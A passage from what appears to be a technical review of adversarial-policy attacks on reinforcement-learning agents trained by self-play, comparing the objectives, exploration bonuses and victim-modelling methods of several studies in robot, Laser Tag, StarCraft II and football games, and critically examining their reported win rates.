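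Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Cheap Talk*, prove related results for a different attack, which sends messages to the victim while it is still learning. If the victim stores its policy as a table, with a separate entry for every combination of situation and message, and starts out treating all messages alike, the attacker's choice of messages does not affect what the victim learns. A victim whose learning method is guaranteed to find an optimal policy will still find one, though perhaps more slowly. But messages substantially harmed victims that learned with neural networks and PPO. A network uses the same weights for many inputs, so what it learns from one message can change how it responds to others.

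A network trained through self-play has to learn that the messages are useless, and training doesn't guarantee that it learns this for every message. Its training partner may settle on a few messages and rarely send the rest, so the network's response to the rare ones could stay close to whatever its random starting weights produced. Czempin and Gleave did not test this explanation, but it would account for why a larger set of messages helps the attacker. If each rare message shifts some signal inside the victim by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1, the largest available shift averages 1.5 with 10 messages, 2.2 with 50 and 3.2 with 1,000. These numbers rise slowly, so they don't explain why the attack starts working somewhere between 10 and 50 messages. That probably depends on how large a shift it takes to make this particular victim fail.

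### Laser Tag needs no messages

The other game, Laser Tag, was already vulnerable. Obstacles on its grid block movement and beams, and each player can see 17 squares ahead, 10 to either side and 2 behind. A player gains a point for tagging its opponent, and Czempin and Gleave made the game zero-sum by taking a point from the tagged player.

The Laser Tag victims trained by self-play for 25 million timesteps, far more than the 3 million used in the work that introduced the game. The adversaries needed fewer than 15 million on average to start outscoring them, which is similar to the 20 million that the robot adversaries trained for. This is up to 60% of the victim's own training in Laser Tag, compared with 1.5% to 2.9% for the robots. The percentages differ mostly because the robot victims had trained for so much longer, not because the Laser Tag victims were much harder to beat.

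The average also obscures large differences in robustness between victims. The adversaries' average performance fell after about 20 million timesteps of training because they did worse against some of the strong victims.

### Which version of the hypothesis survives

One version of the hypothesis is that a victim is safe if its opponent controls only a few numbers in its observation. Laser Tag counts against this, and *Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a successful attack on a robot whose observations are also low-dimensional. Czempin and Gleave conclude that an attack needs fewer dimensions than people had believed. They still consider dimensionality important because the attack on Simple Push needed the messages and because the Laser Tag victims varied so much. The first reason is good, but the second is harder to follow, since all the Laser Tag victims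 had the same kind of observation and the differences between them must have come from something else.

Dimensions also probably can't be compared across games. In Simple Push, the adversary's 50 message numbers give it only 50 options at each timestep, since exactly one of them can be 1. A humanoid's 24 numbers vary continuously and allow a huge range of poses, even within its joint limits. Laser Tag is even harder to compare. A player's field of view covers 20 rows of 21 squares, and its opponent stands on at most one of them. One could say that the opponent controls two coordinates, or that it chooses among up to 420 squares, which would be more options than the 50 messages that were enough in Simple Push.

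The evidence best supports the narrower claim that, within one game, giving the opponent control of more inputs that the victim doesn't need can make a previously resistant victim vulnerable. The evidence for this claim comes from one game and one kind of message. The Sumo results are consistent with it but add little support, because the ants' stability could explain them equally well.

### Victims with memory

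Filan suggested that giving a victim a memory increases the number of dimensions the adversary controls, because the adversary can do different things at different times. Gleave agreed, and mentioned early experiments with rock-paper-scissors. A single round gives the opponent only three options, but ten rounds give it $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ possible sequences, and a network that remembers them all could respond badly to some. An ideal player would choose at random and ignore the history, much as an ideal aggressor would ignore the messages. Gleave said attacks on such networks seemed possible, at least with some training methods.

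The robot games don't show that memory makes a victim easier to beat. The runner in You Shall Not Pass has no memory and loses 86% of its episodes, while the ants have memory and rarely lose to an adversary. When Bansal and colleagues trained the networks with memory, they passed the learning signal back through 10 timesteps. Ten ant poses contain 150 numbers, against 24 for the single pose that the runner sees, so counting the remembered numbers would wrongly predict that the ants are easier to beat. The count may fail partly because a body can't move far in one timestep, so consecutive poses are nearly the same and the adversary has much less freedom than if it could set all 150 numbers independently.

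A fairer test would train Sumo victims with and without memory and attack both. This might be hard, because Bansal and colleagues got poor results in Sumo from networks without memory, and a weak victim could lose because it plays badly rather than because of the attack.

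## Which training objectives produce stronger adversaries?

Gleave and colleagues gave their adversaries one reward per episode, positive for a win and negative for anything else. An adversary trained this way has to win by chance before PPO can reinforce the behaviour that exploits a weakness. Wu and colleagues argue that PPO gives an attacker too little guidance toward such weaknesses. They and two other teams have changed what the adversary tries to maximise.

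### Rewarding changes in the victim's actions

Wu and colleagues reason that self-play has taught the victim to choose good actions, so pushing it toward different ones should make it play worse. A strong reaction to a tiny change in the opponent suggests a weakness, since reacting strongly to a big change may just be sensible play. Their adversary therefore earns extra reward for changing the victim's next action a lot while changing the victim's observation only a little.

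To calculate this reward, the attacker has to predict what the victim would observe and do if the adversary acted differently. It can't look inside the victim, so it trains two extra networks on records of play:

- $H$ predicts the victim's next observation from its current observation and both players' actions. In You Shall Not Pass, it takes in 414 numbers (380 for the runner's observation and 17 joint commands for each robot) and puts out 380.
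- $F$ is a copy of the victim's policy, which learns to predict the runner's 17 joint commands from its observation.

Both networks learn alongside the adversary. Suppose the record shows that the victim observed $o_t$ and took action $a_t$, then observed $o_{t+1}$ and took action $a_{t+1}$. If the adversary's updated policy would have taken a different action $\hat{a}^\alpha_t$ at time $t$, the predicted next observation is $\hat{o}_{t+1} = H(o_t, a_t, \hat{a}^\alpha_t)$, and the extra term is

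$$L_{ad} = \lVert F(\hat{o}_{t+1}) - a_{t+1} \rVert_1 - \lVert \hat{o}_{t+1} - o_{t+1} \rVert_1,$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_1$ adds up the absolute differences. If the new action shifts the victim's observation by 0.2 in total and its joint commands by 0.9, the term is 0.7. Shifts of 1.0 and 1.2 give only 0.2, although the victim's action changes more.

The victim doesn't depend on its opponent equally at every moment. A runner that has already passed the blocker can ignore it, for example. Wu and colleagues estimate this dependence with gradients, which measure how much each output of $F$ changes when one number in the observation changes slightly. Adding these up over the outputs gives an importance score for each number, and the scores form a list $g_t$. The attacker then builds a stripped-down observation that keeps only the numbers describing the adversary, each multiplied by its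 importance, and sets the rest to zero. It compares the actions that $F$ predicts from the full and stripped-down observations:

$$I_t = \lVert F(o_t) - F(o_t \odot g_t \odot M) \rVert_\infty, \qquad \lambda_t = \frac{1}{1 + I_t}.$$

Here $M$ is 1 for entries that describe the adversary and 0 for all others, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and $\lVert \cdot \rVert_\infty$ is the largest single difference. If the two actions are almost the same, the victim is acting mostly on what it observes of the adversary, and $\lambda_t$ is close to 1. If they differ by 4, $\lambda_t$ is 0.2. The weights are then rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the adversary maximises $L_{PPO} + \lambda_t L_{ad}$, where $L_{PPO}$ is the ordinary PPO objective.

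A changed action can still be a good one, though. For example, a runner's joint commands also change a lot when it swerves around a blocker. The PPO term still rewards winning, which should discourage the adversary from provoking reactions that help the runner. The weight is also approximate, because $F$ never trained on observations in which most of the readings for the runner's own body are zero.

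### A gain of ten points

Wu and colleagues tested the attack in You Shall Not Pass and in a simulated game of Pong, where each player moves a paddle to return a ball. They averaged their results over eight training runs with different starting conditions.

| | Plain PPO | Wu and colleagues' attack |
|---|---|---|
| You Shall Not Pass: win rate | about 50% | about 60% |
| You Shall Not Pass: steps to reach 50% | 20 million | 11 million |
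| Pong: win rate | about 90% | about 100% |
| Pong: steps to reach 50% | 1.3 million | 1.0 million |

The new attack's results also varied less between runs. Wu and colleagues present the 60% as their result for MuJoCo, but it comes from this one robot game. In Pong, plain PPO already did well enough that there was little room for improvement.

The weight $\lambda_t$ seems to matter more than the extra term itself. With constant weights of 0.01, 0.05 or 0.08, the adversary won about 50% of episodes, no better than plain PPO. The weight can go up to 1, though, so a larger constant might have worked. Replacing the importance scores with random ones was a better test, and the win rate dropped to about 40%. Three ways of calculating the gradients all gave win rates of about 60%, so the choice of technique made little difference.

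Wu and colleagues also replaced the copied policy $F$ with the victim's real network. This barely changed the results, so errors in the copy were evidently not limiting the attack. The choice of distance measure mattered more. With ordinary straight-line distance instead of the measures they chose, the adversary did worse than plain PPO in You Shall Not Pass, but it did fine in Pong. They attribute this to the large number of dimensions in the robot game. They compared these options on the same game in which they report the 60%, so that figure may be slightly too high.

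### Counting the victim's losses

Guo and colleagues start from a different complaint. In many games, an agent can raise its own score without lowering its opponent's. Their adversary therefore maximises

$$V^\alpha(\pi_\alpha) - V^\nu(\pi_\alpha),$$

where $V^\alpha$ and $V^\nu$ are the expected discounted rewards of the adversary and the victim when the adversary plays $\pi_\alpha$ and the victim's policy stays fixed. In a zero-sum game, $V^\nu = -V^\alpha$, so the difference is just $2V^\alpha$, and whatever maximises one maximises the other. The new objective can favour a different policy only when the game is not zero-sum.

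Bui and colleagues later proved that maximising this difference is the same as ordinary one-player reinforcement learning for the attacker, with the reward $r^\alpha - r^\nu$ at each timestep.

You Shall Not Pass shows how much the choice of reward can matter. Under OpenAI's original scoring, the game isn't zero-sum, because a blocker must still be standing to get the full reward for stopping the runner.

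| Outcome | Blocker's reward | Runner's reward | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runner stopped, blocker standing | 1,000 | −1,000 | 2,000 |
| Runner stopped, blocker fallen | 0 | −1,000 | 1,000 |
| Runner crosses the line | −1,000 | 1,000 | −2,000 |

Compare a blocker that always stays on its feet and wins 47% of episodes with one that lies on the ground and wins 86%. Ignoring the discount factor, their expected rewards are

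$$\text{standing: } 0.47(1000) - 0.53(1000) = -60,$$

$$\text{lying down: } 0.86(0) - 0.14(1000) = -140.$$

An adversary that cares only about its own reward should stay standing. The expected differences between the two players' rewards are

$$\text{standing: } 0.47(2000) - 0.53(2000) = -120,$$

$$\text{lying down: } 0.86(1000) - 0.14(2000) = 580,$$

so an adversary that maximises the difference should lie down. Gleave and colleagues got the same effect more simply, by rewarding the adversary for winning and ignoring whether it had fallen.

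### Keeping updates from backfiring

An update that raises the adversary's score might raise the victim's even more. Guo and colleagues wanted each update to increase the adversary's score minus the victim's, or at least not reduce it. This is difficult because the adversary's data come from the old policy $\pi$, while a new policy $\pi'$ will lead to different situations.

They adapt an argument from trust region policy optimization, a predecessor of PPO. Let $L^\alpha(\pi')$ be an estimate of the adversary's value under the new policy that assumes the situations stay as they were under the old one. The error in this estimate is limited by how much the policy has changed. If $D$ is the largest change in any state, measured by a standard distance between probability distributions called the KL divergence, then

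$$V^\alpha(\pi') \ge L^\alpha(\pi') - C_1 D.$$

Guo and colleagues prove a matching limit on the victim's value from above:

$$V^\nu(\pi') \le L^\nu(\pi') + C_2 D.$$

Subtracting gives

$$V^\alpha(\pi') - V^\nu(\pi') \ge L^\alpha(\pi') - L^\nu(\pi') - (C_1 + C_2) D.$$

If the policy doesn't change, both sides are equal. Any new policy that raises the right-hand side above its starting value must therefore raise the true difference as well. (Guo and colleagues print the constant as $C_1 - C_2$, but their two inequalities give the sum, and the argument works with the sum.)

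The constants are too large to use directly. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $C_2$ is 39,600 times the victim's largest advantage, meaning the most that a single action by the adversary can raise or lower the victim's expected reward compared with the average. An adversary that paid this penalty would hardly change at all. Guo and colleagues therefore replace the penalty with clipping, as PPO does, and maximise the average of

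$$\min\big(\rho_t A^\alpha_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t) A^\alpha_t\big) - \min\big(\rho_t A^\nu_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t) A^\nu_t\big).$$

Here $\rho_t$ and $\mathrm{clip}(\rho_t)$ have the same meaning as in PPO, and the two advantages $A^\alpha_t$ and $A^\nu_t$ measure how much the adversary's action helped each player. Two networks estimate the players' values from the adversary's observations, so the attacker doesn't need the victim's observations. Training takes about 1.4 times as long as plain PPO.

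The guarantee belongs to the version with the penalty and doesn't carry over to the clipped one. The clipping is also looser than PPO's. In a zero-sum game $A^\nu_t = -A^\alpha_t$, and the formula reduces to

$$\rho_t A^\alpha_t + \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t) A^\alpha_t.$$

PPO's objective stops increasing once a good action's probability passes the clipping limit. In this formula, only the clipped half stops increasing, so half the incentive to raise that probability remains. The two methods therefore don't make exactly the same updates, even though they have the same goal in zero-sum games.

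To test whether the bound mattered, Guo and colleagues trained adversaries without it, using a cruder method that subtracts a direct estimate of the victim's value. These adversaries did much worse than those trained with the bound in all five test games, and worse than the original attack in every game but You Shall Not Pass. This shows that a poor way of maximising the difference can fail, but the special formula may still be unnecessary. Bui and colleagues' result suggests that running ordinary PPO on the reward $r^\alpha - r^\nu$ is an easier option, and Guo and colleagues don't include that comparison.

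### Results in five games

The table shows the highest win rate that Guo and colleagues' adversaries reached with each method, after averaging over six runs. The last column gives the average gap between the methods when the runs are compared in pairs. These gaps don't exactly match the differences between the peak win rates.

| Game | Value-difference attack | Plain PPO | Average gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
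| Kick and Defend | 80% | 70% | 8 |
| You Shall Not Pass | 73% | 51% | 24 |
| Sumo Humans | 51% | 36% | 15 |
| StarCraft II | 98% | 31% | 57 |

In the fifth game, Sumo Ants, neither attack won often. The new attack avoided defeat 37.5 percentage points more often than the other because it learned to force a draw by jumping out of the ring.

The gap between training objectives is by far the largest in StarCraft II. Guo and colleagues used a small map on which both players start in separate corners and choose among 165 ready-made combinations of commands. They trained the victim themselves with PPO, and it beat the game's built-in opponents more than 94% of the time. Players earned rewards for winning, collecting resources and killing enemies. An adversary can collect resources without getting in the victim's way, so its own reward was a poor measure of how well it was beating the victim.

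Guo and colleagues then removed the extra rewards, leaving +1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss, which made the game zero-sum. Plain PPO then also won 98% of its games. This setup is closer to the original attack, in which Gleave and colleagues also rewarded only the result. The gap between 98% and 31% therefore mostly reflects an unsuitable reward, and is weak evidence of how well plain PPO works with a suitable one. The extra rewards did speed up the new method, which converged after about 0.8 million steps with them and 1.6 million without.

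The same problem may affect the robot games. Guo and colleagues say they couldn't make those games zero-sum because agents need intermediate rewards to learn basics such as standing and running. But Gleave and colleagues' adversaries learned without these rewards. Some of the 24-point gap in You Shall Not Pass could come from scoring that penalises a blocker for lying down.

The study's supplement includes a related objection, apparently from a reviewer, that the fair comparison in StarCraft II would be an adversary that minimises the victim's reward, because Gleave and colleagues had set out to harm the victim. Guo and colleagues tried this in all five games. In both Sumo games, the adversary kept the victim from winning about as well as the full method did, or better. In StarCraft II, it never won or tied. Guo and colleagues explain that the adversary has to cross a large map before it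 can interfere with the victim, and by then the victim has built an army. An adversary that gets no reward for gathering resources has little incentive to build its own army.

That explanation is plausible, but the test also used only the victim's half of the clipped formula. On its own, this half doesn't limit how much one update can raise the probability of a useful action, so unstable training could have contributed to the failure.

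### When harming the victim harms everyone

An adversary that maximises the difference may still get terrible results for itself. In the game of chicken, two drivers head toward each other and choose whether to swerve. With the payoffs Lauffer and colleagues use, a driver who goes straight while the other swerves gets 1 and the other gets −1. If both go straight, they crash and get −10 each.

Suppose the victim in a game of Chicken always goes straight. If the adversary swerves, it gets −1 and the victim gets 1, a difference of −2. If the adversary also goes straight, they crash and both get −10, a difference of 0. An adversary that maximises the difference between its own reward and the victim's will therefore crash, while one that maximises only its own reward will swerve. In a fully cooperative game, where both players always receive the same reward, the difference is always 0, so this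 objective provides no training signal.

Minimising the victim's reward does give guidance in cooperative games, but it leads to the pointless sabotage described earlier. With the best-response requirement that Lauffer and colleagues add to prevent this, the adversary solves

$$\min_{\pi_\alpha} U_\nu(\pi_\alpha, \pi_\nu) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \pi_\alpha \in BR(\pi'_\nu) \text{ for some } \pi'_\nu,$$

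where $U_\nu$ is the victim's expected reward and $BR$ is the set of best responses. The real victim plays $\pi_\nu$, but $\pi'_\nu$ can be any policy available in the victim's role.

No attacker could check every possible $\pi'_\nu$. The team's algorithm, rational policy gradient, instead trains a stand-in for the victim, called the manipulator. The adversary plays with the manipulator in a separate copy of the game and tries to maximise its own reward there. The manipulator's goal is to be the kind of partner that teaches the adversary habits that will hurt the real victim. If $\theta$ and $\phi$ are the weights of the adversary and the manipulator, one round of training first predicts the adversary's next update,

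$$\theta' = \theta + \eta_1 \nabla_\theta U_\alpha(\theta, \phi),$$

and then adjusts the manipulator to make that update worse for the victim,

$$\phi \leftarrow \phi - \eta_2 \nabla_\phi U_\nu(\theta', \pi_\nu).$$

The step sizes are $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$. The adversary learns different things from different partners, so $\theta'$ depends on $\phi$, and the second line relies on this dependence. The adversary then takes a learning step with the manipulator, which the attacker discards after training. In the cooking game described earlier, the manipulator gives the adversary an incentive to move counterclockwise.

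An adversary trained only with the manipulator could fail with the real victim just because the victim is unfamiliar to it. Lauffer and colleagues therefore also train the adversary with the real victim, giving this practice a weight of 0.1 in the cooking game and 0.15 in the coin game. If the weight is too high, the manipulator loses its influence.

### Weak spots in the rational attack

The attack sometimes misses weaknesses. In the coin game, a victim trained by self-play scored 0.98 in training and 0.96 against the rational adversary, but a variant of the attack cut its score to 0.16. The variant trains another agent to play well with the adversary, and rewards the adversary for the gap between that agent's score and the victim's. The adversary therefore gains nothing from behaviour that would hurt any partner equally.

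The best-response requirement also allows behaviour that the word "rational" might seem to rule out. In chicken, going straight is the best response to a driver who swerves, so the requirement allows it even against a driver who never swerves, and the two crash. Lauffer and colleagues found that in this game, adversaries with and without the requirement both go straight, so a victim that is still learning is forced to swerve. The requirement excludes behaviour that isn't a best response to any opponent, but an adversary can still accept a large loss to hurt the particular victim it meets.

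The algorithm also takes a lot of computation. Its estimates of how the manipulator affects the adversary's learning are noisy, so training needs large batches. In a related algorithm for training varied teammates, adding manipulators made training about three times slower. Lauffer and colleagues have not proved that the method reaches a truly rational policy, and it has no advantage in zero-sum contests like the robot games.

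### What each attack needs to know

Wu and colleagues' attack needs the victim's observation and action at every timestep. They consider this reasonable because both players observe the same environment and can see each other move. That is fairly convincing for Pong, where an observation is 13 numbers. It is less convincing for You Shall Not Pass, because the runner's 380-number observation includes forces on its own body that the blocker doesn't observe, and its joint commands aren't the same as its visible movements. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the attack would be harder if the attacker had to infer this information.

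Guo and colleagues' method requires only the victim's rewards. An attacker can work these out if they depend on who won, but perhaps not if they depend on how many resources the victim has collected out of the attacker's sight. Rational policy gradient requires both the victim's rewards and a copy of the game in which the attacker can control both players.

Guo and colleagues suggest that an attacker who can't see the real victim's rewards could train against a substitute. They trained mediocre agents, which won only 18% of their games against the well-trained victims, then trained adversaries against them. Without further training, the adversaries beat the well-trained victims 70% of the time in Kick and Defend, 77% in You Shall Not Pass, 50% in Sumo Humans and 90% in StarCraft II. But an adversary that beats an opponent it never trained against may just be a good player, especially in StarCraft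 II.

### How fair were the comparisons?

You Shall Not Pass appears in all the robot studies, which makes their results for plain PPO easy to compare.

| Reported by | Plain PPO | New attack | Figure reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gleave and colleagues | 86% | – | Best of five runs |
| Wu and colleagues | about 50% | about 60% | Average of eight runs |
| Guo and colleagues | 51% | 73% | Peak of the average of six runs |
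| Bui and colleagues | 56% | 68% (Guo and colleagues' attack) | 1,000 rounds of play |

Both new attacks have lower win rates than the original report gives for plain PPO. Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to their choice of starting conditions, but part of it must come from comparing their averages with the original report's best of five runs. The new attacks have higher average win rates than plain PPO, and averages are the better guide to a single training run.

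Wu's and Guo's teams both kept the PPO settings that Gleave's team had tuned for the original attack, which should favour plain PPO if anything. Bui's team also found Guo's attack stronger than plain PPO in Kick and Defend (80% versus 48%) and Sumo Humans (36% versus 22%), and they had no obvious reason to favour it because they were promoting a different attack.

Guo and colleagues' choice of victim may have biased their comparison in favor of the new attack. They first trained an adversary with the existing method, plain PPO. Where several agents were available, they then picked as the victim the one that did best against this adversary, which selected for resistance to plain PPO but not to the new attack.

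None of these studies directly compares Wu and colleagues' attack with Guo and colleagues'. The two teams share several members and got nearly the same result for plain PPO in You Shall Not Pass, so the value-difference attack's larger gain there suggests that it is stronger under that game's rewards. Its advantage should largely disappear in a strictly zero-sum game, as it did in the modified StarCraft II. Of the three objectives, only the one that rewards changes in the victim's actions gives a clear reason to expect a better attack in a zero-sum game, and the evidence for it comes from one robot game and Pong.

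## How can an attacker search faster for a weakness?

A good objective doesn't help an adversary that never tries the rewarded behaviour, and an adversary rewarded only for winning may rarely win at first. In You Shall Not Pass, a blocker that moves at random wins less than 1% of episodes. Suppose it wins 0.5%, and every episode lasts the full 500 timesteps. A batch of 16,384 timesteps then holds about 33 episodes. The chance that at least one is a win is $1 - 0.995^{33} \approx 15\%$, so most early updates would have no wins to learn from.

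In *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Policy*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2023) argue that adversaries explore poorly. PPO explores by adding random noise to the joint commands. The noise is independent from one timestep to the next, so it mostly cancels out and rarely moves the body into a new pose and holds it there. Once the adversary finds a behaviour that works half the time, PPO makes that behaviour more probable, and the adversary may stop looking for a better one.

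Researchers have tried to speed up the search by rewarding the adversary for exploration, predicting the victim's moves, examining the victim's network, and having a language model write the reward function.

### Paying for novelty

Gong, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Curiosity-Driven and Victim-Aware Adversarial Policies*, gave the adversary an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. To measure unfamiliarity, they used a technique called random network distillation. Two networks receive the same input. One has random weights that never change, and the other learns to reproduce its outputs. The second network becomes accurate only on the kinds of input it meets often, so its error can serve as the bonus:

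$$e_t = \lVert \hat{g}(\phi(s_t)) - g(\phi(s_t)) \rVert^2.$$

Here $g$ is the fixed network, $\hat{g}$ is the one that learns, and $\phi(s_t)$ is their input at timestep $t$.

If that input were the raw observation, the adversary could earn the bonus with any unusual pose, including poses that make no difference to the victim. Gong and colleagues therefore train another network, $V^\nu$, to predict the victim's future reward, and take $\phi(s_t)$ from its second-to-last layer. This network learns by reducing

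$$\big(V^\nu(s_t) - [\,r^\nu_t + \gamma V^\nu(s_{t+1})\,]\big)^2,$$

where $r^\nu_t$ is the victim's reward. If it predicts 0.9 at one timestep and 0.2 at the next, with no reward in between and $\gamma = 0.99$, the first prediction should have been about 0.2, so training lowers it. To predict well, the network has to pick out the features of a situation that affect the victim's prospects, and the adversary then earns the bonus for new combinations of those features. The attacker needs to know the victim's rewards, but not its observations or weights.

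The adversary maximises its own reward minus the victim's, as in Guo and colleagues' attack, plus the novelty bonus weighted by 0.5 or 1. The table shows the adversary's percentage win rate for three versions of the attack, averaged over five training runs. Each run lasted 20 million timesteps in the robot games and 1.5 million in StarCraft II. Run To Goal is a race between two ants that start face to face.

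| Game | Guo and colleagues' attack | With a bonus for new observations | With the victim-aware bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kick and Defend | 76 | 79 | 84 |
| You Shall Not Pass | 66 | 71 | 76 |
| Sumo Humans | 43 | 44 | 46 |
| Sumo Ants | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Run To Goal (ants) | 3 | 10 | 27 |
| StarCraft II | 96 | 96 | 96 |

The full method gains 7.3 points on average, but more than half of that comes from Run To Goal. Without that game, the average gain is 4 points. Gong and colleagues present the Run To Goal result as the first success against victims whose observations contain relatively few numbers. However, the adversarial ant is still less effective than a normal ant, which beats this victim in 42% of episodes.

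Gong and colleagues also tested their best adversaries on masked victims. In You Shall Not Pass, masking raised the runner's win rate from 28% to 99% against Guo and colleagues' kind of adversary, but only from 18% to 40% against the new one. They conclude that their attack is harder to defend against, which is true, but the result also means that much of its success in this game doesn't depend on what the runner sees. The blocker still lies on the ground in strange poses, and it may be tripping the runner. In Kick and Defend, masking raised the kicker's rate of avoiding defeat from 16% to 90%, so in that game the new adversary still relies mostly on being seen.

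*VCAT* (2024) reuses the combination of a predicted victim value and a novelty bonus in attacks on self-driving policies.

### Four bonuses and a correction

Zheng and colleagues wanted an attack that needs only the result of each episode. Their method, Intrinsically Motivated Adversarial Policy, adds one of four bonuses to the reward for winning.

| Bonus | What earns it |
|---|---|
| State coverage | Reaching states that are rare under the adversary's current policy |
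| Policy coverage | Reaching states that are rare under all the policies it has had so far |
| Risk | Keeping the victim near a state that is bad for it, by default its starting position |
| Divergence | Acting differently from a network that imitates the adversary's past policies |

The two coverage bonuses measure how rare a state is by its distance from the most similar states on record. Suppose the state is just the height of the blocker's torso. The blocker spent much of its early training on the floor, at heights around 0.3, but in the latest batch it stayed between 0.9 and 1.1. If it now drops to 0.3, the closest height in the latest batch is 0.6 away, so the state coverage bonus is large. The full record has many heights close to 0.3, so the policy coverage bonus is small. Policy coverage therefore rewards the adversary less for returning to behavior it has already tried than state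 coverage does.

A bonus can also distract the adversary, which may go on exploring when it should be winning. Zheng and colleagues multiply the bonus by a weight $\tau_k$, which changes after each update $k$:

$$\tau_k = \frac{1}{1 + \lambda_k}, \qquad \lambda_{k+1} = \lambda_k - \eta\,(J_{k+1} - J_k).$$

Here $J_k$ is the adversary's win rate minus 1, $\eta$ is a step size, and $\lambda_k$ starts at 0 and can't go negative. When the win rate falls, $\lambda_k$ rises and the bonus gets less weight. Over many updates, the rule makes $\lambda_k$ equal to $\eta$ times the gap between the best win rate so far and the current one. With $\eta = 10$, an adversary 5 points below its best has $\lambda_k = 0.5$ and a bonus weight of 0.67. Zheng and colleagues describe a gradual shift from exploring to exploiting during training. By this formula, though, the bonus returns to full weight whenever the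 adversary matches its best win rate.

They report that in two-player games, policy coverage with this correction raised the adversary's win rate from 59.64% to 83.91% in You Shall Not Pass and from 47.02% to 56.96% in Kick and Defend. They suggest the gain in Kick and Defend is smaller because the goalie has to stay in a small area in front of the goal.

The new blocker also behaved differently from the one trained with plain PPO, which collapsed and lay still. It moved to intercept the runner and made it fall, which Zheng and colleagues call a natural blocking skill. This may be a better attack, but it is less clear that it exploits a weakness peculiar to this runner, because a blocker that gets in the way should trouble other runners too. A test on a masked runner would help show whether the blocker wins by obstructing the runner or by exploiting such a weakness, but Zheng and colleagues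 don't report one.

Another of their experiments hints at why the bonus works. The method combines a bonus for new states of the adversary's body, with weight $1 - \xi$, and one for new states of the victim's body, with weight $\xi$. The attack did well with $\xi$ at 0.5 or 1, but at 0 its win rate in You Shall Not Pass fell to about 60%, no better than plain PPO. If the formula is right, the gain comes from pushing the victim into new situations, and rewarding new states of the adversary's own body adds little. The paper's text attributes the gain to the adversary's bonus instead, so either the formula or the text probably contains a mistake.

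### Forecasting the victim's moves

The adversary gets only one result to learn from per episode, but it can see how the victim acts at every timestep. Bui and colleagues use this information to train an imitator, a network that copies the victim's policy. At each timestep, the imitator predicts the victim's next action, and the adversary receives the prediction along with its usual observation.

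The imitator learns by competing with a third network, the discriminator, which estimates the probability $D(s, a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ came from the real victim. The imitator earns more when it fools the discriminator. Early in training it has few examples to copy, so Bui and colleagues also tried an enhanced version that maximises

$$\log D(s_t, \tilde{a}^\nu_t) - r^\alpha_t,$$

where $\tilde{a}^\nu_t$ is the imitated action and $r^\alpha_t$ is the adversary's reward. The second term pushes the imitator toward plausible victim actions that would be bad for the adversary, so the adversary prepares for a somewhat tougher opponent than the real one.

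The imitator has to learn while the adversary keeps changing, which changes the situations in which the victim acts. Bui and colleagues prove that the imitator's performance approaches the desired level as the adversary's policy settles. But their bound is very loose. With $\gamma = 0.99$, it multiplies the square root of the remaining difference between policies, measured by KL divergence, by more than 23,000.

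They trained adversaries for 35 million timesteps and tested each over 1,000 rounds. The table shows win rates in percent.

| Game | Normal opponent | Plain PPO | Guo and colleagues' attack | Imitator | Enhanced imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kick and Defend | 28 | 48 | 80 | 85 | 89 |
| You Shall Not Pass | 38 | 56 | 68 | 58 | 67 |
| Sumo Humans | 7 | 22 | 36 | 73 | 72 |
| Sumo Ants | 39 | 10 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

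The imitators build on the objective from Guo and colleagues, whose attack is therefore the right baseline for judging how much the forecasts help. The forecasts help a lot in Sumo Humans, a little in Kick and Defend and not at all in You Shall Not Pass, where the plain imitator does 10 points worse.

To check whether the adversaries use the forecasts, Bui and colleagues replaced everything they observed about the victim with zeros, but let the imitator keep passing them its predictions. In Sumo Humans, the adversary with the enhanced imitator still won 66% of rounds, while the win rate of Guo and colleagues' adversary fell from 36% to 1%. The forecasts can evidently replace most of what the adversary would have learned by watching the victim.

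In You Shall Not Pass, blinding the adversaries made little difference even without forecasts. Plain PPO fell from 56% to 48%, and the attack by Guo and colleagues fell from 68% to 65%, while the normal blocker fell from 38% to 1%. A normal blocker has to see the runner to stop it, but these adversaries seem to follow a routine that hardly depends on what the runner does. That would explain why predicting the runner's moves didn't help.

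The blinded results for Kick and Defend are harder to interpret because they exactly match the ordinary results, even for the normal goalie. This may be a copying error in the paper.

The Sumo adversary trained with an imitator kneels on both knees and dodges attacks. This looks more like good defence than a way to confuse the victim, and anticipating a tackle would help any wrestler avoid it.

### Reading the victim's network

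Casper and colleagues let their adversaries directly read the information about the victim that the imitator has to estimate from outside. They used Google Research Football, in which each agent controls a team of 11 players. The 20 victims trained for 50 million timesteps each, half of them against a rule-based opponent and half against another learning agent. The adversaries then trained with PPO, also for 50 million timesteps.

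At every timestep, the attacker runs the victim's network and feeds information from it into the adversary's network. The information enters at both the first and last fully connected layers, so the adversary can use it in both complicated and simple ways. The probabilities of the victim's next actions help the adversary prepare a reply. The victim's estimate of its future reward, with the sign reversed, is roughly what the adversary's value estimate should be. The victim's activations show how its network represents the match.

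All three kinds of white-box adversary learned faster than the black-box version and ended with higher scores. The two that received activations did best. One-sided tests across the 20 victims gave p-values of 0.00001 and 0.00002 for these two, and 0.006 for the adversary that received only action probabilities and value estimates.

The victim's value estimate may be less useful than it seems, because it reflects the opponents the victim trained against. KataGo's estimated chance of winning, for example, stayed near 100% until just before it lost its ring of stones. If a football agent also overestimates its chances, its estimate will be most misleading when the attack is working.

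These adversaries also read the victim's network during the match. In football, both players observe the whole pitch, so an attacker who has the victim's weights could run a copy of the victim alongside the game. In the robot games, the weights alone would not be enough, because the adversary doesn't receive the victim's full observation.

Casper and colleagues count any policy that makes the victim fail as adversarial, whether or not it exploits something specific to that victim. Their adversaries trained for as long as the victims did, so some of the improvement could come from playing football better rather than from exploiting the victim's particular weaknesses.

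### Letting a language model write the reward

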